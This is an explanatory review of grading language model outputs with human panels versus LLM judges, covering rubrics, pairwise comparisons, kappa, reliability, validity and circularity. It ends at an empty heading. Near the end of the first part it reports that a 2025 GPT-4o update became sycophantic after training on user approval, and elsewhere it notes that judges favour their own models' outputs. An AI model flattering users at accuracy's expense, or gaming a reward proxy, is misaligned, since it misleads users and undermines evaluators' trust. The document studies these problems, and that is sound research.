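# Human evaluation of language models versus LLM judges: cost, reproducibility and shared blind spots

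## How people and models grade language model outputs

A language model is a program that writes text in response to a request, called a prompt. Developers grade that text to compare models and to train new ones. A script can grade some responses automatically by comparing a sum with the known answer or running code against a set of tests. Most prompts have no answer key. A legal memo or a summary of a long report can be good in some ways and bad in others, so a grader has to read it and judge it.

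The grader may be a person or another model. A human panel is a group of people recruited to grade the same outputs under common instructions. A model judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade language model outputs. Using a model judge is also called LLM-as-a-judge, where LLM stands for large language model. Model judges have spread quickly since early studies such as *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023).

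### Grading formats

In a pairwise comparison, the grader reads two outputs written for the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used this format to test models on professional work from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which they ranked, writing down their reasons. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The main result was a win rate, the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the model's work to a human professional's.

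A rubric is a written list of criteria that the grader uses to score an output, and it can be long. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) supplies 2,593 human-written criteria for research tasks, about 26 per task, and allows partial credit. In a simpler method, the grader gives one number on a scale without using separate criteria, but the choice of scale affects the outcome. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on three scales. Overall, the people and the models agreed most on a scale of 0 to 5 and least on 0 to 10.

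Researchers rarely justify their choice between comparisons and rubrics. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both in *JudgmentBench*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, which gave them a ranking to check the grades against. Then 51 lawyers graded the answers. In pairwise comparisons, the lawyers chose the answer intended to be better 66.9% of the time. Their rubric scores put that answer ahead only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, which is barely above the 50% expected by chance. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes, and the median rubric evaluation took 4.7.

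Length may explain much of this result, because the higher-level answers were almost always longer. Yang and colleagues therefore regenerated the weaker answer in 300 pairs to make it the longer one, then asked some of the lawyers to judge those pairs again. The share choosing the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. A longer legal answer may well contain more useful analysis, so the drop does not prove a bias, but it suggests that pairwise grading is quick partly because graders rely on cues they can see at a glance. Rubrics also record which criterion an answer failed, an advantage that the win rates do not measure.

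Written rubrics seem to help model judges most when they score one answer at a time. *MENLO* (2025), a study of answers in 47 languages, reports that rubrics raised judges' accuracy in predicting preferences by 2.5 points for answers scored singly and by roughly 1 point for answers compared in pairs.

### Who does the grading

Crowdworkers do small paid tasks through online marketplaces. They are quick to recruit, and panels can be very small. For one comparison in *ProactBench* (2026), a test of whether models go beyond what the user asked for, eight workers from the recruitment site Prolific supplied 146 ratings. Crowdworkers can judge whether an answer is clear and seems to address the question, but they usually can't tell whether a contract clause would be enforceable.

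More experience did not bring lawyers closer to the intended ranking in the study by Yang and colleagues, although domain experts should in principle be better able to judge answers in their field. The lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. Those with four to seven years of practice picked the higher-level answer in about 74% of comparisons, and those with twenty years or more in about 56%. The senior lawyers may have cared less about length, or valued something the writing model's instructions left out. The groups were also small, so chance may explain some of the difference.

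Ordinary users are the third source of grades. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a platform where visitors put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. Chat products collect simpler feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users know what they wanted better than recruited graders do, but they don't follow shared grading instructions, and they often ask questions whose answers they cannot check.

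### One answer, two routes

One legal task in *JudgmentBench* was to find the provisions in a services agreement that a change of control of the company would trigger. The task's rubric has three criteria. The writing model received the task and passages that a search tool had picked from the agreement, then wrote a memo.

The human grader, a lawyer, logs in to a web page that shows the task and the memo, with a button for downloading the full agreement. The instructions advise spending no more than 20 minutes on each evaluation and permit skimming or searching long documents. A lawyer assigned the rubric format scores the memo criterion by criterion. A lawyer assigned the comparison format sees a second memo beside the first and must choose one, because the study did not allow ties. Comments are optional in both formats.

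For model grading, the researchers give the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a single long prompt containing an instruction to act as a careful legal evaluator, the task, passages from the agreement, the memo and the rubric. The judge returns a structured record with a yes or no for each desirable feature, a count of each fault and any comments. When comparing two memos, it returns the letter A or B with comments on each.

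The lawyer can open the whole agreement, while the LLM judge, like the writing model, works from excerpts. If the search tool missed a relevant clause, the memo will probably omit it and the judge can't detect the omission.

The order of the answers can also affect a model judge's verdict. *Chatbot Arena* therefore ran its judge twice on each pair of answers, swapping their order the second time.

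Researchers then combine the verdicts. Rubric points are simply averaged in this study, whereas comparisons go into a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each quality level a strength θ such that

P(A beats B) = exp(θ_A) / (exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B)).

A gap of 0.7 between two strengths means that the stronger side wins about two comparisons in three.

The same rubric can work differently for a model than for human graders. GPT-5.4 awarded more points for desirable features as answers went from intermediate to good to excellent (9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 on average), but it also deducted more for faults (1.9, 2.3 and 3.0). The resulting totals were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, which put the excellent answers last. When Yang and colleagues removed the deductions, the model's ranking improved substantially. Removing them from the lawyers' scores made little difference.

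### Where graders enter the training pipeline

Grades are also used to train models. The training pipeline is the sequence of data, raters, reward models and model judges that shaped the model under test. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the classic version at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started with a model trained only to predict the next word of existing text and took it through four steps.

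1. **Example answers.** A team of 40 contractors, chosen through a screening test, wrote examples of good answers. The model learned to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Preference data.** The contractors ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, across about 33,000 prompts. Records of this kind, showing which outputs raters preferred, are preference data.
3. **Reward model.** The researchers trained a second model on those rankings to predict which output the contractors would prefer. It expresses its prediction as a single score.
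4. **Reinforcement learning.** The main model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and the training procedure made high-scoring answers more likely. This step used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

Human raters take part directly in the first two steps. After that, the reward model applies their preferences to answers they never saw. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure therefore fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. Contractors also did the main evaluation of the finished model. A separate group who had produced no training data preferred its outputs at about the same rate as those who had, which is some reassurance, though both groups did the same job for the same employer.

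Models have since moved into every step. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's example answers come from people or from existing models, and its reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, covering matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For open-ended tasks, a model judge armed with a rubric increasingly supplies the reward. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) sets out the usual arithmetic. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

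reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights).

If a rubric gives 5 points for each of two desirable features and −2 for a fault, an answer with one of the features and the fault scores (5 − 2) / 10 = 0.3.

Some developers have dropped the separate reward model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its models of that name, describes a system in which the model being trained also uses rubrics to grade answers to hard-to-verify tasks. Training improves the model's grading and writing together, and needs only a small set of human annotations. Other developers train one model to judge using another model's verdicts. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained small judges on yes-or-no verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and also measured judges' performance against GPT-4o's labels. If GPT-4o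 habitually misreads some kind of criterion, a small judge that copies the mistake is marked correct.

A grader can share the training pipeline's blind spots. A blind spot is a kind of error that a grader regularly fails to notice or penalise. Suppose the contractors who ranked the outputs never checked citations. The reward model would then have learned little from their rankings about penalising false citations, and training would have done little to discourage them. A later human panel working under similar instructions and time limits would tend to pass the same citations, as would a model judge trained on similar preference data. A panel of specialists or a judge with access to a search engine might still catch the error.

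### Agreement, reliability and validity

The usual way to check a grader is to compare it with another one. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. It is easy to compute and easy to overrate, because two graders will agree on many items by luck if one verdict is much more common than the other. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

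A kappa of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

Two graders who each pass 80 of 100 answers and give the same verdict on 80 have a raw agreement of 80% but a kappa of only 0.375. If each passed answers at random at that rate, both would pass an answer 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both would fail it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Kappa is low because the graders often disagree about which answers should fail. They both pass 70 answers and both fail 10, so the second grader passed half of the 20 answers that the first failed. A grader who passed every answer without reading it would also agree with the first on 80% of answers, but with a kappa of 0.

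Experts often agree at similar rates. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Their raw agreement was 71.4% and their kappa about 0.43, with closer agreement on law and regulation than on the arts. Patwardhan and colleagues found 71% raw agreement between pairs of professionals and 66% between professionals and an automated grader. Their measure gives half credit when one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner, and it doesn't correct for chance, so neither figure can be converted directly into a kappa.

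Agreement leaves open whether the graders are right. Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is whether it captures the thing it is meant to measure. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, tie the two ideas to different kinds of error: random error harms reliability, and systematic error harms validity. Averaging over more graders reduces the random kind but leaves a shared bias where it was. An example of a measurement that is reliable but not valid:

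A grader that always picks the longer of two answers gives the same verdict every time it compares them. It is measuring length, so it would pick the longer answer even if that answer were wrong.

On the legal tasks described above, a grader that always picked the longer answer would have matched the intended ranking in 99.3% of the pairs that Yang and colleagues used, compared with 66.9% for the lawyers. Two panels can also each be consistent but differ from one another. On the 0-to-5 scale, Li and colleagues measured a reliability of 0.957 within their human panel and 0.944 within their panel of models, where 1 is perfect, but agreement between the two panels' average scores was 0.853.

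A model trained to score well on a measure can raise its score without improving the quality the measure is meant to capture. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had been trained with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an additional reward. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. OpenAI initially assessed that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, its standard evaluations had generally looked good, and users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and began withdrawing it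 three days later.

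## Three views on who should grade

People who study evaluation could draw three lessons from the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. One is that OpenAI should have trusted its expert testers. Another is that the company lacked an automated test for sycophancy, which a model judge could have run on thousands of conversations before the release. A third is that users' approval was perhaps the wrong thing to aim for.

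Each lesson fits a broader view of who should grade. Much of the dispute over human versus model grading comes from research on search engines, where assessors have judged whether documents are relevant to a query since the 1960s.

### People as the reference

The case for human graders is that the systems are meant to be useful to people. A search engine's results, for example, are good only if they help the person searching. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, conclude that only people can supply a gold standard, the set of judgements that researchers treat as the truth. A model has no task of its own, so it can only predict what a person with a task would find useful.

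A search engine makes the same kind of prediction when it ranks documents. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) therefore treats searching and grading as a single problem. Soboroff argues that if a model were an excellent judge of relevance, developers would use it as the search engine, and that using it as the grader measures how closely other systems resemble it. Soboroff works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sponsors a long-running series of search tests, but wrote the article in a personal capacity.

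Soboroff also offers a short proof that a fixed answer key caps scores. Suppose a model writes the key and marks documents A, B and C as relevant but misses D, which is also relevant. A better search engine loses marks for returning D, while a system that reproduces the model's list, including its mistake, gets a perfect score. A stronger model developed later also loses marks wherever it corrects the old one. A key written by people caps scores too, but at human performance, which search developers have traditionally aimed for. Soboroff allows an exception for a judge that has more information than the systems under test, for instance from training on human judgements of the same test questions.

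The proof doesn't directly apply to pairwise comparisons of open-ended answers, because a judge may recognise a better answer than it could have written. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues list the lack of an upper limit as one advantage of the win rate. But a judge that can't follow an answer's reasoning may well mark the answer down.

Circularity is a separate worry. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli and colleagues, 2023) warned that if one model both finds the documents and grades the results, its score could be perfect regardless of their quality. Systems built on different principles might be penalized. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can happen without cheating, when a system picks up a judge's habits through its training data or through design choices that the two happen to share. Clarke and Dietz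 expect agreement between model judges and people to weaken as developers build such judges into their products. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

Once researchers have validated an LLM judge against people, they cannot use the judge's own grades to show that it is still reliable. The validation covers only the systems that people graded at the time, while evaluation is usually meant to identify the best of the next generation. On this argument, only fresh human judgements can show whether the judge still works on newer systems.

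People also bring a range of knowledge and opinion. Dietz and colleagues worry that model judges will penalise unconventional but valid answers, and they doubt that prompting a model to play different characters can replace a panel of people from different backgrounds. Faggioli and colleagues point out that the company that owns a judge can change it without telling anyone. Outsiders also can't check what data it was trained on. A human expert who signs off an evaluation, by contrast, can be held responsible for it.

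Few people who hold this view want humans to do all the grading. In the essay *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, Dietz criticises two common practices: having people merely correct an LLM judge's scores, which tend to sway them, and having people grade long answers alone against a complex rubric, which is tedious and often leads to different grades. Dietz would rather have experts decide what information an answer needs, then have a model look for it in large volumes of text. Soboroff suggests that a model could check for assessors' mistakes.

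Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI took a practical version of this position in 2025. They released an automated grader because expert grading is expensive, but they did not consider it a full substitute for experts and still recommended expert comparison.

Chehbouni and colleagues are harder to place, because their criticism of model judges also casts doubt on human panels. Researchers have mostly justified model judges by showing that their scores correlate with human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues object that those ratings may themselves be poor, because studies often define criteria such as fluency vaguely or not at all.

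### Model judges as replacements

Faggioli and colleagues asked, as sceptics, whether it would matter who had made a judgement if nobody could tell a model's from a person's. Their question is also a good starting point for the case in favour of LLM judges. Anyone who thinks it wouldn't matter need only add that models can make such judgements and that using them has practical advantages.

The early papers argued mainly for the first premise. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues explored using strong models such as GPT-4 in place of human graders. Chiang and Lee (2023) stressed that models did exceptionally well on unfamiliar tasks when given only the instructions, which would let a researcher give a model the same guidelines as a human rater. Kocmi and Federmann reasoned that a model able to translate might also be able to tell good translations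 from bad ones. Chehbouni and colleagues, who quote all three papers, reply that a model's weakness at a task may also limit its ability to judge that task. Models have improved greatly since 2023, which strengthens the argument from capability but doesn't address the worry about circularity.

In practice, model judges are quick and cheap, and they do not tire. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) add in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that model judges avoid the human tendency to misread guidelines. Using them can also spare people from grading violent or abusive material.

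LLM judges are also easier to inspect than human raters. Researchers can publish a judge's prompt, run it again on the same answers, or change one line of a rubric to see which grades move. A judge will also write a reason for each grade, which human raters often don't do. These reasons call for some caution because they can sound convincing without reflecting how the model reached the grade.

A further premise is that human panels are less reliable than the term "gold standard" suggests. Raters get tired and disagree with one another. Even Soboroff, who firmly opposes model-written answer keys, accepts that assessors make mistakes and that someone else with the same need would judge differently. Demanding that a model agree perfectly with a panel is unreasonable when the panel's own members disagree.

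Calderon and colleagues propose that a model should replace human annotators if its labels are at least as good as theirs once researchers account for the time and money it saves. The usual agreement scores have no accepted pass mark, and they can show how close a model's labels are to people's but not whether they are better. Calderon and colleagues offer a statistical test for deciding whether a model should replace annotators on a particular task, which needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 examples. They don't claim that models can replace people everywhere, and they warn about bias and about tasks that need specialist knowledge.

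Others have gone further. Thomas and colleagues, who used model labels for a major commercial search engine, claimed that the labels were faster, cheaper and more accurate than those from outside contractors. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that judgements from an automated tool called UMBRELA could replace fully manual ones in academic tests of search systems, and that human help brought no obvious benefit. Clarke and Dietz wrote their paper to dispute that conclusion.

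Defenders of model judges have some answers to the circularity problem. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one family of models for evaluation and keeping it out of every system under test. Researchers could also have several models vote and discard the vote of any model related to the system being graded. Neither approach fully solves the problem, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

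The moderate positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Calderon and colleagues and Clarke and Dietz would all start by having people grade a sample. Calderon and colleagues would then let a model that passes the test label the rest of the study. Clarke and Dietz are considering test collections that researchers will reuse for years, and they expect a good result to stop holding once developers optimise their systems against the judge.

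### Outcomes for users

Several researchers who run trials with users think that approval from any grader is the wrong target. They would measure what happened to the person who used the model, such as whether they made a correct decision or learned something. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) argues that these outcomes depend on the user, the context and the course of the conversation, so a grader can't determine them from the text.

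A patient seeking medical advice, for example, has to work out which symptoms to mention, pick the sound advice out of the reply and then act on it. A grader who sees a complete question and a finished answer misses all of this. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recommend systematic testing with human users before public release. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, compares such testing to the clinical trials required for new medicines.

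Developers typically train models to win approval in brief, isolated conversations, but people go on using them for months. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, warn that, because of this mismatch, a habit that pleases people in one conversation could harm them over many. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, urge developers to look beyond immediate satisfaction to long-term well-being. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, want evaluations designed for sustained use. Harms such as social manipulation and over-reliance, both listed in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (2024), would not show up in a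 single reply. That paper also criticises existing tests for assuming that every user has the same experience.

If these premises hold, a larger human panel or a better model judge would just measure the wrong thing more precisely.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, reach a similar position for a different reason. They argue that benchmarks steer development, so tests that pit a model against a person encourage developers to build replacements for people. They would measure how much more a person can achieve with the model's help, as well as things like learning, mental effort and whether the person relies on the model when they should.

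Studies with human participants are expensive and slow, since researchers have to obtain ethical approval and recruit people. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose three tiers of evaluation: cheap tests of the model alone for basic screening, substitutes such as simulated users while developers are refining a design, and real participants for systems close to release. They don't want the final evaluation to rely on simulated users, which probably underrepresent the fatigue, emotion and variety of real people.

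Outcome studies still need graders. Bean and colleagues relied on doctors to decide which answers were correct, and Ibrahim and colleagues used a model judge to check that their chatbots behaved as intended. Some outcomes, such as satisfaction with one's social life, are themselves ratings. For other work, the outcome may take years to appear. A badly drafted contract clause, for example, might do no damage until there is a dispute.

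Some researchers take a view between this position and the case for human graders. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), a study of tools that write personalised research reports, advocates moving beyond purely simulated evaluation and asking users for feedback. That feedback is still a form of approval, but it comes from the person who needed the report.

### The questions in dispute

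Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much accountability is worth. Most of it turns on six factual questions.

1. What does agreement between people and model judges show? If judges agree with experts as well as experts agree with one another, even on close calls between strong systems, advocates of human grading lose much of their reason to object. If the agreement comes mostly from easy cases, the argument for replacement is much weaker.

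2. Do model judges share the errors of the models they grade? Largely independent errors would answer the circularity objection. If the errors are correlated even between models from different companies, adding more judges won't help much.

3. Do human raters share the training pipeline's blind spots? The case for people assumes that they stand outside the model's lineage. If ordinary raters reward the same confident mistakes that training rewarded, the case shrinks to specialists with time to check.

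4. Do ratings track what users need? If they reliably predict good decisions and long-term benefit, most trials are an expensive way to learn what a panel could have told the developer. If people often approve of answers that leave them worse off, neither human nor model ratings are enough by themselves.

5. How well can researchers repeat each kind of evaluation? Defenders of model judges would have to give ground if rewording a prompt or updating the judge changed which system wins. Advocates of human grading have a similar problem if a second panel, working under the same instructions, reaches a different result.

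6. What does each method cost, and can researchers combine them? If a small set of human grades can correct a large set of model grades, the choice becomes one of proportions. If the correction needs nearly as many human grades as a full panel would supply, the savings disappear and the older choice between people and models returns.

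## What agreement between human raters and model judges shows

The case for replacing human graders rests largely on one early comparison. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80% of open-ended chat questions, about as often as people agreed with one another. The figure is accurate, but it excludes ties and comes from models that differed widely in quality.

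### The 2023 result

MT-Bench is a test of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. Zheng and colleagues defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen graders give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. On the opening questions, GPT-4 and a person agreed 85% of the time, while two people agreed 81%.

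These figures exclude ties. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and the researchers also counted a changed verdict as a tie. When they included ties, agreement fell to 66% between GPT-4 and people and to 63% between two people. The higher figures therefore cover about two thirds of the comparisons, and the excluded third presumably contains many of the closest ones.

Many of the remaining comparisons were easy. One of the six models, LLaMA-13B, had no training as a chatbot. When a user asked it for three examples of how a central bank's bond purchases affect daily life, it mostly repeated that the money supply would increase, while the other model gave three real examples. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two models being compared had similar win rates, and close to 100% of the time when one was much stronger. A researcher could therefore raise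 a judge's agreement score just by adding weak models to the test.

### Agreement on professional work

GDPval is a harder test of a judge because the best models' work is close in quality to the professionals' work it is compared with. Practitioners with an average of 14 years' experience built its 1,320 tasks from their own work. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on each of the 220 public tasks, and three experts compared every result with a human professional's work. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

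The work was unlabelled, but the researchers did not edit its style, so an expert could sometimes have guessed which model produced it. For example, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Patwardhan and colleagues then measured how often their automated grader, based on GPT-5, reached the same verdict as the experts:

agreement = mean of 1 − |H − A|

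H is the expert's score and A is the automated grader's. Each is 1 for preferring the model's work, 0 for preferring the human's and 0.5 for a tie. To compare two experts, the researchers replaced A with the second expert's score.

The automated grader's agreement with the experts was 65.7%, and the experts' agreement with one another was 70.8%. A grader that always answered "tie" without reading anything would score at least 50% on this scale, because it would get 0.5 each time the expert picked a winner and 1 each time the expert also called a tie. The automated grader scored 15.7 points above that 50%, about three quarters of the experts' 20.8-point margin.

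The 65.7% also excludes 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader often failed to grade or was likely to grade unreliably. Some required internet access, and others running software in languages other than Python.

The grader agreed with experts less when it assessed work by capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to models' tendency to favour their own responses. Part of the drop arises because strong models' work is harder to tell from a professional's, so experts also agreed less with one another about it. But the gap between the grader's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with one another was smallest for other companies' models, so difficulty doesn't explain the whole drop. A developer that uses its own model as a judge gets the least dependable verdicts on its newest systems, which are usually the ones it most wants to evaluate.

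Agreement had already been lower in specialist fields. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs in Expert Knowledge Tasks*, Szymanski and colleagues (2024) asked registered dietitians and clinical psychologists to compare pairs of model answers in their own fields. The experts' overall preferences matched those of model judges 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. Those judges are now several generations old, so the figures are better treated as a historical record than as an estimate of what current models can do.

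### Chance, ties and changing rankings

Much stronger models are now available as judges. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 of them, including some released as late as March 2026, and collected about 541,000 judgements on three benchmarks. MT-Bench records which answer people preferred, JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which one answer is marked as better.

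On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement was 33.8 to 41.3 points higher than its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest kappa, agreed with people 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement and recommend reporting kappa as the main figure.

Chance alone can't explain a gap that large between raw agreement and kappa. If two graders agree on 85% of items and would agree on half of them by chance, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. If they would agree on only a third by chance, kappa is 0.78. Norman and colleagues report values around 0.48 for judges at that level of raw agreement. The likely reason is that their raw figure excludes every comparison that people called a tie, while their kappa seems to include them. Zheng and colleagues found 66% agreement with ties included, which gives a kappa of 0.49 if chance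 agreement is one third, almost the same as the newer judges' kappa. The gap averaged about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench, close to what the chance correction alone would produce.

A judge with a reported 85% agreement with human raters on MT-Bench may agree with them much less often when the test includes pairs that people found too close to call.

The choice of benchmark also changed which judges ranked highest. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench but near the bottom on JudgeBench, where its kappa was 0.283. MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth on MT-Bench to fifth on JudgeBench. One reason is that the MT-Bench kappas all lie between 0.376 and 0.511, so a tiny difference can move a judge several places, whereas the JudgeBench kappas range from 0.271 to 0.875. The benchmarks also reward different abilities, and a judge that predicts people's preferences well may still miss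 a mathematical error.

Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the reasoning that several of the newer models normally do before answering. Those models might have done better with full reasoning, especially on JudgeBench.

### Different tasks and different people

Agreement varies even more between tasks in a broader collection. *LLMs instead of Human Judges* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on more than 70,000 items from 20 datasets that people had already annotated. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 on a test of instruction following and −0.24 on one set of judgements about whether conversations were safe. A negative kappa means less agreement than chance would produce. Some models often refused to answer safety questions, and the researchers filled the gaps with random labels, but these pull kappa towards zero, not below it.

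No model agreed best with human judgements on every quality. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 came closest on acceptability and verbosity, for instance, while two open models from Mistral did better on coherence. All the models matched human judgements more closely on text written by people than on text written by machines, which is a drawback when using them to grade other models.

How closely models agree with people depends on the rubric, even when the graders stay the same. In an experiment reported in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models and three people rated the same answers to questions about culture. Agreement was measured by correlation, which is 0 when two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. On task quality, the correlation between models and people was 0.418, or 88% of the 0.474 between people. On two more subjective rubrics, it was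 only 58% and 66% of the correlation between people.

Agreement can change even more when a different group of people does the rating. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used SummEval, a dataset of 16 systems' summaries of 100 news articles (1,600 summaries in total). Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had one model judge score the same summaries and compared its scores with each group's average. Across the four qualities, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and from 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers.

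The crowdworkers were consistent with one another, so carelessness is unlikely to explain their disagreement with the judge. Each worker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. A weak judge doesn't explain it either. When Narayanan replaced a very small model with one 64 times larger, the judge's average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowd stayed close to zero. The experts' average ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the judge's did, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.07.

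Both panels were reliable by the usual standard. For coherence, the estimated reliability of the average rating was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd. Reliability doesn't show what raters were responding to, so Narayanan calculated how much of the variation in scores depended on which system had written the summary. The share was 18% to 34% for the experts. For the crowd it was about 1%, no more than random shuffling would produce. The crowd's ratings depended more on the source article, which accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation.

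A panel that consistently scored summaries of football reports higher than summaries of court cases would produce repeatable ratings. Those ratings would not help anyone choose between two summarisers, because every system had summarised the same articles. The crowdworkers may have done something similar, although Narayanan could not identify what in the articles they were reacting to, and summary length didn't explain it.

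The rating procedure, rather than expertise, may explain the difference between the panels. The experts rated the summaries in two rounds and could see one another's earlier scores in the second, whereas the crowdworkers rated them once and anonymously. The study also covers only one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt. It is hard to repeat on other data because few datasets include separate ratings from two groups for the same items.

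Bavaresco and colleagues found the opposite on graded ratings, where every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. Their averages mostly compare experts on some datasets with non-experts on others, so task differences may have contributed. Narayanan's comparison is cleaner because the summaries were identical, but it is only one case. Together, the two results rule out any simple rule about which people a model judge will resemble. Anyone claiming that a judge "agrees with humans" needs to specify which humans and what task.

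### What pooled labels hide

Most studies merge several human ratings into one label, usually the average or the median, and treat it as the correct answer instead of comparing the judge with individual raters. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects results on three software engineering tasks. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle several raters and ordered scales.

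The median of several people's ratings is usually easier to match than any one person's rating because it smooths out individual quirks. If researchers compare a model judge with the median but compare people only with one another, the judge has an advantage. He and colleagues removed this advantage by comparing each person with the median of the others.

The effect was clear for commit messages, the short notes programmers write to record what they changed and why. Six people had rated each of 400 messages. Nine students had rated 124 pieces of code for readability. In the table below, a message is contested if its highest and lowest human ratings were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

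| Ratings | Judge and pooled label | People with one another | One person and the others' pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well the message describes the change | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| How well it explains the reason | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| The reason, contested messages only | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Code readability | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

GPT-4, the judge for commit messages, appeared to do better than people at rating the explanation of a change (0.75 versus 0.69). When a person was scored against the same easier target, GPT-4 was slightly behind. Its lead on the contested messages shrank from 0.23 to 0.06, which was not statistically significant. On readability, the judge Mistral Large also went from slightly ahead to behind, but there were so few pieces of code that the difference could be due to chance.

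Looking only at contested items is also misleading. Three people rated each of 1,163 short descriptions of code. On the most disputed ones, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the pooled label was 0.41 to 0.45, while agreement among the people was close to zero. But the researchers picked those items because the raters disagreed on them, which guaranteed low agreement among the raters but not between GPT-4-turbo and the pooled label.

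He and colleagues tested this by using one human rater as the judge. They used the other two raters to decide which descriptions were contested, and measured the first rater's agreement with them. The human judge led by 0.48 on descriptions of Java code and 0.39 on Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo on the same items. GPT-4-turbo's apparent superiority was therefore no greater than an ordinary rater's.

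He and colleagues also tested five newer judges. Three were single models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and the other two were systems that combine the verdicts of several model agents. Each agreed with the pooled label more closely than the original judge in at most four of nine comparisons. Even on descriptions that all three people had rated identically, the newer judges often gave a different score. They may have applied the criteria differently, since even a very capable model can interpret "concise" more or less strictly than a particular panel does.

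### The alternative annotator test

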